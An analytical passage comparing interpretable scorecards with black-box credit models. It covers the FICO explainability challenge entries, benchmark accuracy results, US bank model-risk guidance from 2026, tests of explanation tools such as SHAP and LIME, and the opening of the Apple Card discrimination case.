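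The challenge text called for models with "both high accuracy and explainability", and for written explanations of how they worked. Most teams trained a complex black-box model and explained it afterwards. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, Rudin and Radin (2019) describe this approach as the goal of the competition and write that a team from Duke University broke the rules by submitting an interpretable model. That seems too strong, because the challenge text did not require a black box.

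Data scientists at FICO judged the entries. According to FICO's announcement of the winners, the top score depended on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and on how long the explanations took to read. This method clearly favored short explanations, and it did not measure whether a refused applicant would have understood them. A team from IBM won, New York University came second, and Duke received a separate recognition award.

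### The Duke model

Chen, Lin and colleagues described the Duke entry, which they call a two-layer additive risk model, in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) and gave a fuller account in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021).

The model first turns each feature into a few yes/no questions. One feature, ExternalRiskEstimate, is a score on which higher is better. The program searches for the cut-point that best separates defaulters from repayers, splits the data there, and repeats the search within the parts. It arrives at 64, 71, 76 and 81, and asks whether the person's value is below each of them. Someone with a value of 33 answers yes four times and collects 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points. Everyone with a recorded value also gets −1.094, so the total is 1.799. The result is a row of a scorecard in which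 more points mean more risk:

| ExternalRiskEstimate | Points |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

FICO asked for monotonic constraints, which require the predicted risk to move in one direction, or stay level, as a feature increases. This is why the points in this table can only fall as the value rises. Duke's model asks whether the value is below each cut-point, so a lower value can only add yes answers, and the model only has to forbid negative points for a yes. For features that should raise the risk, such as the number of recent enquiries, it asks whether the value is at or above each cut-point instead. Features without a required direction get ordinary bands, whose points may go up and down.

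Lenders want such constraints partly to prevent reversals like the one in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, where a long credit history counted against an applicant. The constraints also ensure one of the conditions that counterfactual explanations depend on. But someone has to specify the directions correctly. FICO's table, as reproduced in a tutorial for IBM's explanation software, AI Explainability 360, lists risk as decreasing as the number of accounts ever 60 or 90 days late increases. This is almost certainly an error, and a model constrained this way would at best ignore those accounts and at worst lower an applicant's estimated risk because of them.

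Next, the model sorts the 23 features into ten groups of one to four related features, which the team chose from the data description. Each group has its own small model that estimates the chance of default from those features alone:

r_k = σ(b_k + sum of the points in group k), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. ExternalRiskEstimate forms a group by itself, and 1.799 points there become a subscore of 81.9%. The second layer combines the ten subscores into the final estimate:

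r = σ(b + α1r1 + ... + α10r10).

None of the weights α may be negative, so a worse subscore never improves the final result. The simplest way to train the model is to fit the ten small models separately and then fit the weights.

For one demonstration case, the model estimates a 95.2% risk of default. The largest contributions to the sum are 1.973 from the delinquency group and 1.947 from the group for length of credit history. The program gives as reasons the two questions that added most within each of the two groups with the largest contributions. For this person, the third reason is an average account age of 48 months or less, and the fourth is an average account age of 69 months or less. Anyone who meets the third condition also meets the fourth, so the list contains only three different reasons. The program also measures contributions from zero rather than from a reference set of accepted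 applicants, so a group with a large weight may rank high for almost everyone.

The Duke team added two kinds of summary. The first is a short rule that holds without exception in the data. For example, the model predicts default for all 700 people whose ExternalRiskEstimate is 63 or less and whose card balances are at least 73% of their limits. The program finds the smallest number of conditions that excludes everyone with the opposite prediction, then looks for a rule of about that length that covers more people. In a test on all the records, the shortest rules had 2.9 conditions on average. Such a rule describes the model's predictions, not its calculation, and may leave out features to which the model gave considerable weight. The rule also may not hold for a new applicant.

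The second summary shows the five people from past cases who satisfy the applicant's rule and share the most yes/no answers with the applicant. In the published example, the model had predicted default for all five and four did default, which gives the reader some idea of how often the model is wrong. However, everyone who satisfies the rule gets the same prediction, so the summary can never show a refused applicant a similar person whom the model would have accepted, which is the comparison they would most like to see.

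### IBM's short rules

IBM's entry used the method in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). It produces rules, each made of conditions joined by "and", and predicts default if any rule applies. The modeller limits the total complexity of the rules, counting one for each rule and one for each condition in it. Within that limit, the method minimises the number of defaulters to whom no rule applies plus the number of times a rule applies to someone who repaid.

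There are too many possible rules to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the best mixture of them, temporarily allowing fractions of a rule. It then solves a second problem to find a missing rule that would lower the total error, adds it, and repeats until no such rule exists or time runs out. Finally, it picks whole rules from those it has collected.

The IBM tutorial applies a simplified version of the method to FICO's data and gets a model with only two rules. It predicts default if ExternalRiskEstimate is 75 or less and the person has at most 17 satisfactory accounts, or if ExternalRiskEstimate is 72 or less and the person has more than 17. The model was right for 69.7% of the test cases. The full method produces slightly longer rules and is right for close to 72%.

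### Accuracy on the same records

Chen and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, trained each model on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and averaged the results over all ten choices of test part. The table gives each model's accuracy and area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen repayer, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

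| Model | Readable | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, two layers | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Duke, one layer | Yes | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression, no constraints | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest (averaged trees) | No | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| IBM's rules | Yes | 71.1% | 0.621 |

Duke's model correctly classified six more applicants per thousand than XGBoost, while its accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test parts. The result is good evidence that making the model readable reduced accuracy very little on these data, though it doesn't establish that Duke's model is better. The monotonic constraints don't seem to have reduced accuracy, since the constrained one-layer model did slightly better than unconstrained logistic regression on the same yes/no questions.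 The second layer added almost no accuracy, and its main benefit is the ten subscores.

The AUC of 0.621 for IBM's rules is probably too low. For a model whose only outputs are yes and no, AUC as usually calculated is the average of its success rates on defaulters and repayers. Since the two outcomes are almost evenly split, 71.1% accuracy implies an AUC of about 0.71. Chen and colleagues are more convincing when they object that a yes/no rule can't rank applicants who get the same answer, which a lender needs to do if it sets interest rates by risk.

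The black boxes may also not have been set up well. *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin*, a post on the personal blog Skeptric, raises this doubt about Rudin's work in general. On the original features, without Duke's yes/no questions, XGBoost reached only 70.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.782. Boosted trees choose their own cut-points, so such a large loss without the questions suggests that better settings might have helped. IBM's tutorial is a partial check from another team. Its weighted combination of simple rules and features reached 72.6% accuracy, better than its neural network.

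### A score among the features, and codes for missing records

ExternalRiskEstimate is a risk score. FICO's data dictionary describes it as a "consolidated version of risk markers", and the records do not contain its formula. Both of IBM's rules depend on it. In Duke's model, the published points imply that its subscore ranges from about 20% for people who score 81 or more to 82% for people who score below 64.

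This weakens the claim that either model is fully interpretable. An applicant told that their external estimate was below 64 learns little more than that another model scored them badly. The estimate may also explain part of the accuracy result. If it already captures complicated patterns in the credit file, a complex model has fewer left to find. A fairer test would remove the estimate and compare the models again.

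The data also use negative numbers for missing values. The code −9 means no credit bureau record or no investigation, −8 means no usable accounts or enquiries, and −7 means the condition never occurred. For "months since most recent delinquency", −7 is a good sign, because the person has never been late. A program that treats −7 as an ordinary number will place it next to zero, the value for someone who is late now.

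Duke gave each code its own points. The code −9 for ExternalRiskEstimate adds 1.094, slightly more than a poor score of 64 to 70 adds. IBM's tutorial converts all three codes to "missing", which removes the distinction between a clean record and an absent one. Some records contain only −9, so they are identical and every model must give them the same prediction. OpenML's version leaves them out. The codes also affect explanations. One of Duke's summaries predicts low risk for 294 people partly because the time since their last enquiry is "missing", which an applicant would not understand unless the lender explained that no usable enquiry was on file.

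### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist on the Duke team, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes tends to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build models that are interpretable from the start. The central step in her argument, quoted in a 2019 summary on Adrian Colyer's blog, is that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original.

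Her other reasons are practical. Someone may have mistyped a number in the record, and people can double-check only a calculation they can follow. Companies profit from complicated, proprietary models but don't bear the consequences when the models are wrong. In slides for a 2021 Philadelphia Fed conference, Rudin adds that explaining a black box gives it unnecessary authority, and that most methods are equally accurate on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a credit file). According to Chen and colleagues, when an economic shock makes past defaults a poor guide, a lender has to adjust its model by hand, so it must know what each feature contributes.

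Rudin wants a rule that forbids black boxes in high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model is just as accurate, according to IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*. Her proposal is more moderate than the title of her paper suggests, because it would permit a black box that predicts better.

The argument about imperfect explanations is less decisive than it sounds. An explanation can be incomplete and still true, as Duke's own summaries are, and a lender can test whether post-hoc explanations are true of a particular model. The argument from equal accuracy is stronger, because if a readable model predicts as well as a black box, the lender gains nothing from the black box that would justify its use to applicants.

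Lenders might object that applicants would game a published model. Chen and colleagues reply that in a properly built model, whatever improves the score also reduces the risk. Repaying a debt does both, but an applicant can also lower card utilisation by asking for a higher limit, which improves the score without reducing the risk. Secrecy also has commercial value. In their competition paper, Chen and colleagues doubted that FICO would want to release a fully readable model even if one existed, and thought they might have served the needs of FICO's customers better than those of FICO itself.

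### What a few points of accuracy are worth

The case for complex models is based on comparisons larger than a single competition. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and others, which tested 41 methods on several credit datasets. Ensembles, which combine many small models, consistently raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05.

A difference of this size would matter to a large lender. Suppose that 100,000 people apply, 10,000 of them would default, and the lender accepts the safest 80,000. If the scores of defaulters and repayers follow two bell curves of equal width, the lender would accept about 5,050 defaulters using a model with an AUC of 0.75 and about 4,580 using one with an AUC of 0.78. At a loss of $5,000 per default, avoiding those 470 defaults would save roughly $2.3 million. The lender could instead keep the number of defaults the same and accept about 2,900 more people.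 Better prediction may also reduce the capital that regulators require a bank to hold, by 12.4% to 17% according to research by Alonso and Carbó that Schwartz and colleagues cite.

Some of these gains go to applicants. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells machine-learning models to lenders, argues that an inaccurate model either gives people loans they can't repay or refuses people who would have repaid. The company reports that in many cases lenders that switched to its kind of model approved 40% more Black and Hispanic borrowers without more defaults. If that is right, requiring a simple model could harm refused applicants more than a poor explanation does.

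Zest AI also disputes that simple models are easy to understand. Such models often use a few dozen features, many of them ratios, and a large weight has little effect if the feature barely varies between applicants. Lenders already use computers to produce reasons from simple models. The company therefore thinks an explanation should be judged by whether its method is valid, and it considers Shapley-based methods valid. To check the reasons it gives, it replaces the applicant's values for the features behind each reason with those of approved borrowers, then scores the applicant again. When the reason was recent delinquencies, the score improved by 28% on average and the reason fell 13 places in the ranking.

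Zest AI is right that a scorecard alone doesn't determine which reasons to give for a refusal, as the letters for the applicant with 90 points showed. Its claims about accuracy are weaker evidence, because it sells the models and gives no data behind the 40% figure. The lenders it describes were also replacing older models, so the improvement may come from new data or from curves that an additive model could also have fitted. The replacement test shows that a stated reason affected the score, but a feature missing from the letter may have affected it more.

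### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies allow a more direct test. Schwartz and colleagues used loans from the online platform Lending Club, where about 20% of borrowers defaulted. They trained their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones, which resembles how a lender uses a model more closely than a random split does. Kanziga and colleagues used data on 30,000 card holders in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted the following month, and the East African survey, where the task was to predict whether a person owned a bank account.

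| Study and data | Readable model, AUC | XGBoost, AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, FICO home equity | Two-layer additive, 0.806 | 0.800 | +0.006 |
| Schwartz and colleagues, Lending Club | Explainable boosting machine, 0.674 | 0.669 | +0.006 |
| Schwartz and colleagues, Lending Club | Logistic regression, 0.665 | 0.669 | −0.003 |
| Kanziga and colleagues, Taiwan | Logistic scorecard, 0.719 | 0.775 | −0.056 |
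| Kanziga and colleagues, East Africa | Logistic scorecard, 0.854 | 0.873 | −0.019 |

On the Lending Club data, there was no accuracy gap between readable and opaque models. Schwartz and colleagues found that ten of the 87 features were enough, and that adding up to nine pairwise terms improved one measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%. One such term made people with high incomes and small loans look riskier than people with low incomes and large loans, so leaving the terms out also avoided a reason that few borrowers would accept. However, they did not tune XGBoost extensively, and the borrower's FICO score was among the two most important features in every model, so the readable model relied partly on another score, as with FICO's home-equity data.

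An interpretable design does not guarantee this result. Schwartz and colleagues also tried a penalised logistic tree model, which turns the splits of very small decision trees into yes/no features and fits a logistic regression that drops the less useful ones. It predicted less well than both XGBoost and the explainable boosting machine.

On the Taiwanese data, the scorecard lost nearly six AUC points, slightly more than expected from the 2015 benchmark. The features were mostly six months of bills and payments, with no ready-made credit score. This history may contain combinations of features that no additive model can capture, or this scorecard may have been a poor one. Fitting an explainable boosting machine to the same data would help distinguish these possibilities, but Kanziga and colleagues compared only the scorecard, XGBoost and their hybrid.

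In Taiwan, the hybrid, a scorecard with a boosted-tree correction, recovered the lost accuracy with an AUC of 0.776. But only 6% of its predictions came almost entirely from the scorecard, and for 65% the correction was large enough that the researchers classed them as driven by machine learning. The lender therefore regains the accuracy mostly by giving up a calculation that people can read. In East Africa, the hybrid had an AUC of 0.869, and the shares were 6% and 59%.

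A model can also be transparent but too long to read. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) began with a single equation that multiplies 42 features together, each raised to its own power. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on what share of flagged borrowers default and what share of defaulters the model flags. Guessing would score 0.101 on their Lending Club data. The full equation scored 0.886, and a version with about seven features scored 0.885. When they turned it into a scorecard with one cut-point per feature, the score fell to 0.329.

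Their study does not include a black box, so it measures the accuracy lost by simplifying a readable model, not the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model over a black box. Its Lending Club features also include interest received and the size of the last payment, which a lender can't know when someone applies. The scorecard's steep drop in accuracy is partly due to its single cut-point per feature, which the researchers placed at the median without trying to improve it. Duke's model used four cut-points for ExternalRiskEstimate alone, and its step-shaped contributions were no less accurate than XGBoost on FICO's data.

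A lender that wanted to follow Rudin's rule would have to measure the accuracy gap on its own applicants, since results differ so much between datasets. In the method Schwartz and colleagues describe, the lender trains a black box on all the features, ranks them with SHAP, fits a readable model to the top ten or twenty, and compares the two models on later loans. The lender has a good reason to consider the black box if the readable model trails by three AUC points after a serious attempt to improve it, but not if the gap is as small as on the Lending Club data.

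## What US bank examiners ask for, and a test of whether explanation tools supply it

A bank that chooses a black box for its extra accuracy has to justify the choice to its own validators and to government examiners. The validators check the model before the bank uses it, and the examiners may later check the validators' work. Both groups need to know how the model will treat future applicants, including kinds of people who rarely appeared in the data.

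### What a validator has to establish

A model is conceptually sound if its design makes sense for its purpose. The validator asks why the developers chose these features, this period of data and this definition of default, and whether each relationship in the model is believable. The validator can check the relationships in a scorecard by reading its table, and would send the model back to its developers if applicants gained points for seriously late accounts. To check a black box, the validator needs a tool that reveals such relationships.

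Some checks, such as outcomes analysis, need no explanation of the model. The validator compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers an 8% chance of default, so 80 defaults were expected, but 120 occurred. If the defaults were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in ten thousand tries, so the model underestimates their risk. But the comparison doesn't show why. A recession may have raised everyone's risk, in which case the bank can raise all its risk estimates. Or a new website may be sending the bank applicants whose files the model scores wrongly, in which case the bank may have to rebuild the model. To tell these cases apart, the validator needs an explanation of what drives the predictions across many borrowers.

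The validator also has to check whether the model still works on later data and identify where it should not be used. For example, a model fitted to credit-card applicants may do badly on car loans. The documentation must cover all of this and let an expert who did not build the model find its assumptions and repeat its tests. US regulators call that expert's work "effective challenge", and they want the expert to have the right skills, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

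A complete set of refusal letters would be a poor substitute, even if every stated reason were correct, because the letters would cover only refused applicants, and a bank's loan losses come from the applicants it accepts.

### The guidance of 2011 and its replacement

The main US guidance on model risk management used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, wrote together in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and continued monitoring.

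The agencies mention interpretability in one sentence, where they write that examining a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank can therefore support a black box by measuring what drives its output, or by comparing it with a second model, such as a readable one fitted to the same loans. The agencies don't define an interpretability measure, say how accurate one must be, or tell banks to prefer readable models, although they count complexity among the things that increase a model's risk.

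The guidance covers scorecards and boosted trees because both are based on statistical theory. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because both are new and changing quickly.

In the guidance, the agencies also promise that a bank's failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". But in a footnote they keep the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. The same footnote refers to existing rules on the status of guidance, which was never law, so the promise may change less than it seems to. An examiner who finds an untested credit model can still intervene, but has to show that it breaks a law or endangers the bank, not just that a validation report is missing.

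This text gives applicants little direct protection. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and their examples are financial losses, errors in financial reports, and flawed financial and risk management decisions. A model that wrongly refuses 2,000 reliable borrowers may cost the bank very little.

On the same day, the OCC bulletin that announced the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) cite the 1997 guidance when they write that the developer of a lending model has to show that each relationship in it is intuitive and defensible. SR 26-2 covers bank models of every kind and has no such requirement for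 credit models.

The OCC (2026) defends the change as a way to "reduce unnecessary burden" and to fit examinations to each bank's risks. Apart from the bank's costs, another reason for the change is that hundreds of relationships are hard to justify one by one, and a bank that had to do so might drop features that predict well but have no obvious explanation. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), from a nonprofit research centre, reports that banks have adopted machine learning more slowly in lending than in fraud detection, partly for regulatory reasons. It also estimates that about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history. Better models and new data might help these people.

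However, adoption is slow partly because banks are unsure what examiners will accept, and shorter guidance doesn't remove that uncertainty. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. A large bank with its own specialists can probably do this, but banks that had hoped to learn which explanation tools are good enough still don't know.

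### The framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners look at banks' use of "super intelligence". Following an executive order issued that autumn, the agency uses this term for what US law had called artificial intelligence, including systems that don't surpass people. The framework covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, among many other uses. But April's model risk principles still apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and the OCC considers the framework more applicable to the systems that April's guidance left out. A boosted-tree credit model therefore still falls mainly under SR 26-2.

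According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one factor a bank may consider when it classifies how risky a use of AI is, along with the effect on customers, whether the decision can be reversed, and how autonomously the system acts. The summary also states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but its complexity and opacity may make it harder to "explain an outcome" or notice a violation.

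The OCC suggests that the classification may depend more on possible consequences, human oversight and how far the bank hands over decisions than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By this reasoning, a scorecard and a neural network that both decide on mortgages would start at a similar risk level, and the network's opacity would be one of several reasons to raise the network's risk level.

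Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations and that banks need not use it to assess themselves. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

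The OCC can answer that lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, whatever technology they use. That answer works reasonably well for ordinary credit models, but it is weaker for a generative system that helps decide on loans, because SR 26-2 excludes the system and the November framework sets no standard for it. Banks may soon use such systems. The law firm Goodwin's note *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes a spring report in which the OCC named a lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods as problems of advanced AI. The OCC also said in the report that banks might consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for material financial decisions.

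### Seven companies, ten models

"Interpretability measures" can support a black box only if they work. FinRegLab and two Stanford professors, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested them on credit models, with funding from JPMorgan Chase, a Mastercard centre and the investor Flourish Ventures. Seven companies, including Zest AI, Fiddler and H2O.ai, applied their commercial tools. The researchers also tested free tools, including LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

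Blattner and colleagues used records from a US credit bureau on about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether a person would have a severe delinquency or a written-off debt on any card, or go bankrupt, within 24 months of opening the account. There were 652 features. The researchers left credit scores out of their own four models, which avoids the problem with FICO's competition data, whose features included another score. They trained the models on about half of the people and tested them on the rest. Of the people in the test half whose outcome was known, 15% defaulted. The outcome was unknown for about a third, mainly because a lender had refused them.

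| Model | Built by | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Researchers | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | Researchers | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | Researchers | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | Researchers | 652 | 0.860 |
| Six further models | Four of the companies | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 |

XGBoost beat logistic regression by five AUC points, about as much as on the Taiwanese card data. Part of this gap comes from the features, since automatic selection left the logistic regression with only 44, and part may come from tuning, which the researchers did systematically only for the two large models. One of the company models used just 20 features and a proprietary method designed to be transparent. The study doesn't identify which result belongs to which company, but even the lowest of the six scored 0.844, so the 20-feature model predicted better than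 the logistic regression. A lender therefore shouldn't assume it must give up all five points to have a model it can read.

### Whether the tools named the right features

For the main test, the researchers chose 3,000 people whose chance of default was above 10% according to XGBoost, and treated them as refused credit. They then used tools from five companies and four free tools to identify the four features that contributed most to each refusal. A tool has fidelity if it reliably identifies features that matter to the model's prediction, and the researchers measured this in two ways.

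In one test, the researchers looked for other applicants who resembled the refused person on the four named features and checked whether the model would refuse them too. If those features drove the refusal, the model should refuse most of these applicants. In the other test, the researchers improved the named features, left the rest of the record unchanged, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. They compared this drop with the drops from improving randomly chosen features and features closely correlated with the named ones.

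Some tools clearly beat both comparisons, for simple and complex models alike, while others did no better than random choice. All the tools with high fidelity used a version of SHAP and picked the features whose contributions raised the predicted risk the most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP contributions by size and ignored their direction, did well on the simple models but poorly on the complex ones.

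A tool that ranks factors by the size of their contribution and ignores direction can list an applicant's strengths as reasons for refusal. Suppose late payments add 0.9 to someone's log-odds of default, card utilisation adds 0.4, and a long credit history lowers them by 1.2. The tool would put the credit history first among the causes of the refusal, although it helped the applicant most. Two banks could both truthfully report that they use SHAP, and one of them could be sending out wrong reasons like this. An examiner therefore needs to know how a bank has set up its method as well as which method it uses.

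The good tools had mixed results on the two tests. Most of the similar applicants were refusals too, but improving the named features lowered the predicted risk only modestly. Blattner and colleagues attribute this to correlated features and to the small weight of each feature in a complex model. If a model has separate features for mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, improving the first leaves the other two still indicating the same trouble. The same problem arose when the companies had to find each refused person a realistic way to get approved within a year. For complex models, the suggested changes were often too few or too small to reverse the decision, unless the researchers allowed many changes or impractically large ones. Changing whole groups of related features worked better.

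Consistency, the second property in the study, is the degree to which different tools identify the same features. The high-fidelity tools largely agreed with each other and had little in common with the low-fidelity tools. They agreed less on complex models, but most of the disagreement disappeared once the researchers accounted for correlations and families of features, for example by counting all three measures of late mortgage payment as one. The fidelity tests are better evidence for the tools than this agreement is, because the high-fidelity tools all used SHAP and could share its faults, while neither fidelity test relies on Shapley values.

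### Changing conditions and unequal results

A validator will care most about a further test, in which the researchers applied the models to data from another period. Some tools found features that accounted for a significant part of the change in the models' predictions and performance, but others again did no better than chance. A tool that finds such features could help a validator decide between the recession and the new website in the earlier example. The researchers also warn, with medium confidence, that a short list of important features can hide how a model behaves in unusual situations. A feature that matters a great deal to 2% of applicants may be left off the list, even though rare cases are among those a validator most needs to examine.

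The study also covered fairness tools. The researchers estimated from names and addresses whether each applicant was Black or Hispanic, or non-Hispanic white. Some tools identified features that accounted for much of the difference in predictions between the two groups. The difference shrank considerably when the researchers gave both groups the same distribution of those features. But when they followed the companies' advice and removed the few features that contributed most, the model became much less accurate and not significantly fairer. Automated methods that optimized for both accuracy and a smaller difference during training did better. So a tool may correctly identify the source of a disparity without helping much to reduce it.

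All these results are relative, because the data came from real people and nobody knows which features truly drove each refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov did know this in their simulation. The models were also less refined than those that banks use, and the bureau hid the names of some features, so the researchers couldn't test how to turn technical drivers into the reasons given in a letter. They also didn't assess what a validator gains from an inherently readable model. The companies' results are anonymous, so a bank can't use the study to choose a supplier, but it can run the same tests on its own model.

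### Why explanation methods disagree

Two tools can also identify different features when both work as intended, because they measure different things. Suppose a model adds 2 to the log-odds of default when card utilisation is above 80%, and doesn't otherwise use that feature. An applicant's utilisation is 95%.

With an approved applicant at 30% utilisation as the baseline, SHAP assigns utilisation the full 2. LIME relies mainly on cases close to the applicant. If most of these have utilisation between 90% and 100%, the model treats them alike, so LIME assigns utilisation almost nothing. Permutation importance may also be low if few applicants are above 80%. SHAP shows how this applicant differs from an approved one, LIME shows what a small change would do, and permutation importance shows how much the model's accuracy depends on the feature across all applicants. An applicant who wants to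 know why they failed needs the SHAP result, while a validator might want all three.

Features that act together cause another kind of disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues examined a Wells Fargo proposal to choose refusal reasons with Shapley values, and it is open to this problem. In one example, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds together, but nothing separately. Delinquency and enquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so credit history and utilisation get 2 each, and a letter with two reasons lists delinquency and enquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau had misreported utilisation, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

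Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this case but fail when a model applies a single penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

### Why the tests of explanations disagree too

Tests of which explanation method is most faithful to the model conflict with each other, just as the methods can. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight published criteria, which fall into three families. The first requires an explanation's numbers to predict how the score changes when the features change. The second requires the score to move when someone removes or alters the named features. The third requires either that the named features be enough by themselves to produce the score, or that the score hold steady when the other features change.

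The researchers use a small constructed model to prove that these demands can conflict. The model has four yes/no features, here called A to D, and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, and removing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Three explanations of the score of 20 each rank a different pair of features first.

| Top two features | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Fall in score if only these two remain (lower is better) | Fall in score if these two are removed (higher is better) |
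|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. The first predicts the four single removals without error. But A contributes most when the other three features are present, and A and B alone produce a score of only 1. The model also has the kind of regularity lenders ask for, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The example proves that such conflicts are possible, but doesn't show how often they occur in real credit models.

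One of FinRegLab's two tests of refusal reasons improves the named features, which is a version of altering them to see whether the score moves. The other looks for similar applicants, which is closer to asking whether those features are enough on their own, since the neighbours share them and may differ in everything else. This difference may partly explain why the same tools looked better on one test than on the other. Neither test checked whether the tools got the sizes of the contributions right, so the study is better evidence for using them to select reasons than for trusting a figure such as "utilisation added 0.4".

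Shanklin and colleagues argue that no criterion is correct in general. An explanation is faithful if it is accurate about the model, but a list of features can't be checked for accuracy until the bank decides what the list means. The use of the explanation can narrow that choice. For a refusal letter, they favour comparing the applicant with someone near the approval cut-off. Wells Fargo's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

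A bank free to choose its criterion may choose one that its tool passes. Shanklin and colleagues want the bank to report and justify its choice, but this helps only if somebody reads the report critically. The independent expert described in SR 26-2 should do that, and could ask the developers to name the criterion before they see any results.

### What the banks report

FinRegLab based its April 2026 framework on discussions among banks in a working group under Project REACh, an OCC programme on access to credit. The framework mainly reflects the experience of large banks that build their own models. For lenders that use machine learning, choosing, setting up and validating explanation tools have become risk-management questions in themselves. FinRegLab treats the difficulties as serious but manageable, and notes that many of them also arose with older scoring methods. Lenders, groups of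 employees and regulators' staff also differ widely in how well they know machine-learning models, which is another obstacle.

The framework also recommends examining the whole lending process as well as the score, since fixed rules or a loan officer may override the model. The laboratory tests can't supply this practical advice. The framework does not discuss fair lending in depth, because federal regulators were changing the rules. Its contributors are banks with an interest in using such models, and they did not necessarily endorse every practice in it. It is therefore better evidence of what large banks consider workable than of how well their explanations perform.

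*Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, an earlier FinRegLab policy paper, urged regulators to specify which qualities an explanation tool should have. SR 26-2 does not do this. The agencies could still set a minimum standard by asking each bank to compare the features its tool identifies with features drawn at random. They would not have to prescribe a tool or decide which criterion is best. The comparison can be made without knowing the true reasons, and several of the tools in the FinRegLab study would have failed it.

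## Upstart and Apple Card: what an explanation can and cannot show about discrimination

A good explanation tool can identify the features that led to one person's refusal, but finding out whether a lender discriminates usually requires comparing many decisions across groups of people. Two US investigations, one of Apple Card and one of the online lending platform Upstart, made that comparison in different ways and reached different results.

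### The Apple Card complaint

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched Apple Card in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. He suspected that an algorithm was discriminating by sex, and a customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference in limits. One of Apple's founders then reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, re-examined both women's files and within days raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made cardholders wait six months to appeal.

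The bank had no legal duty to explain the women's limits. US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they open an account with a lower limit than the customer expected.

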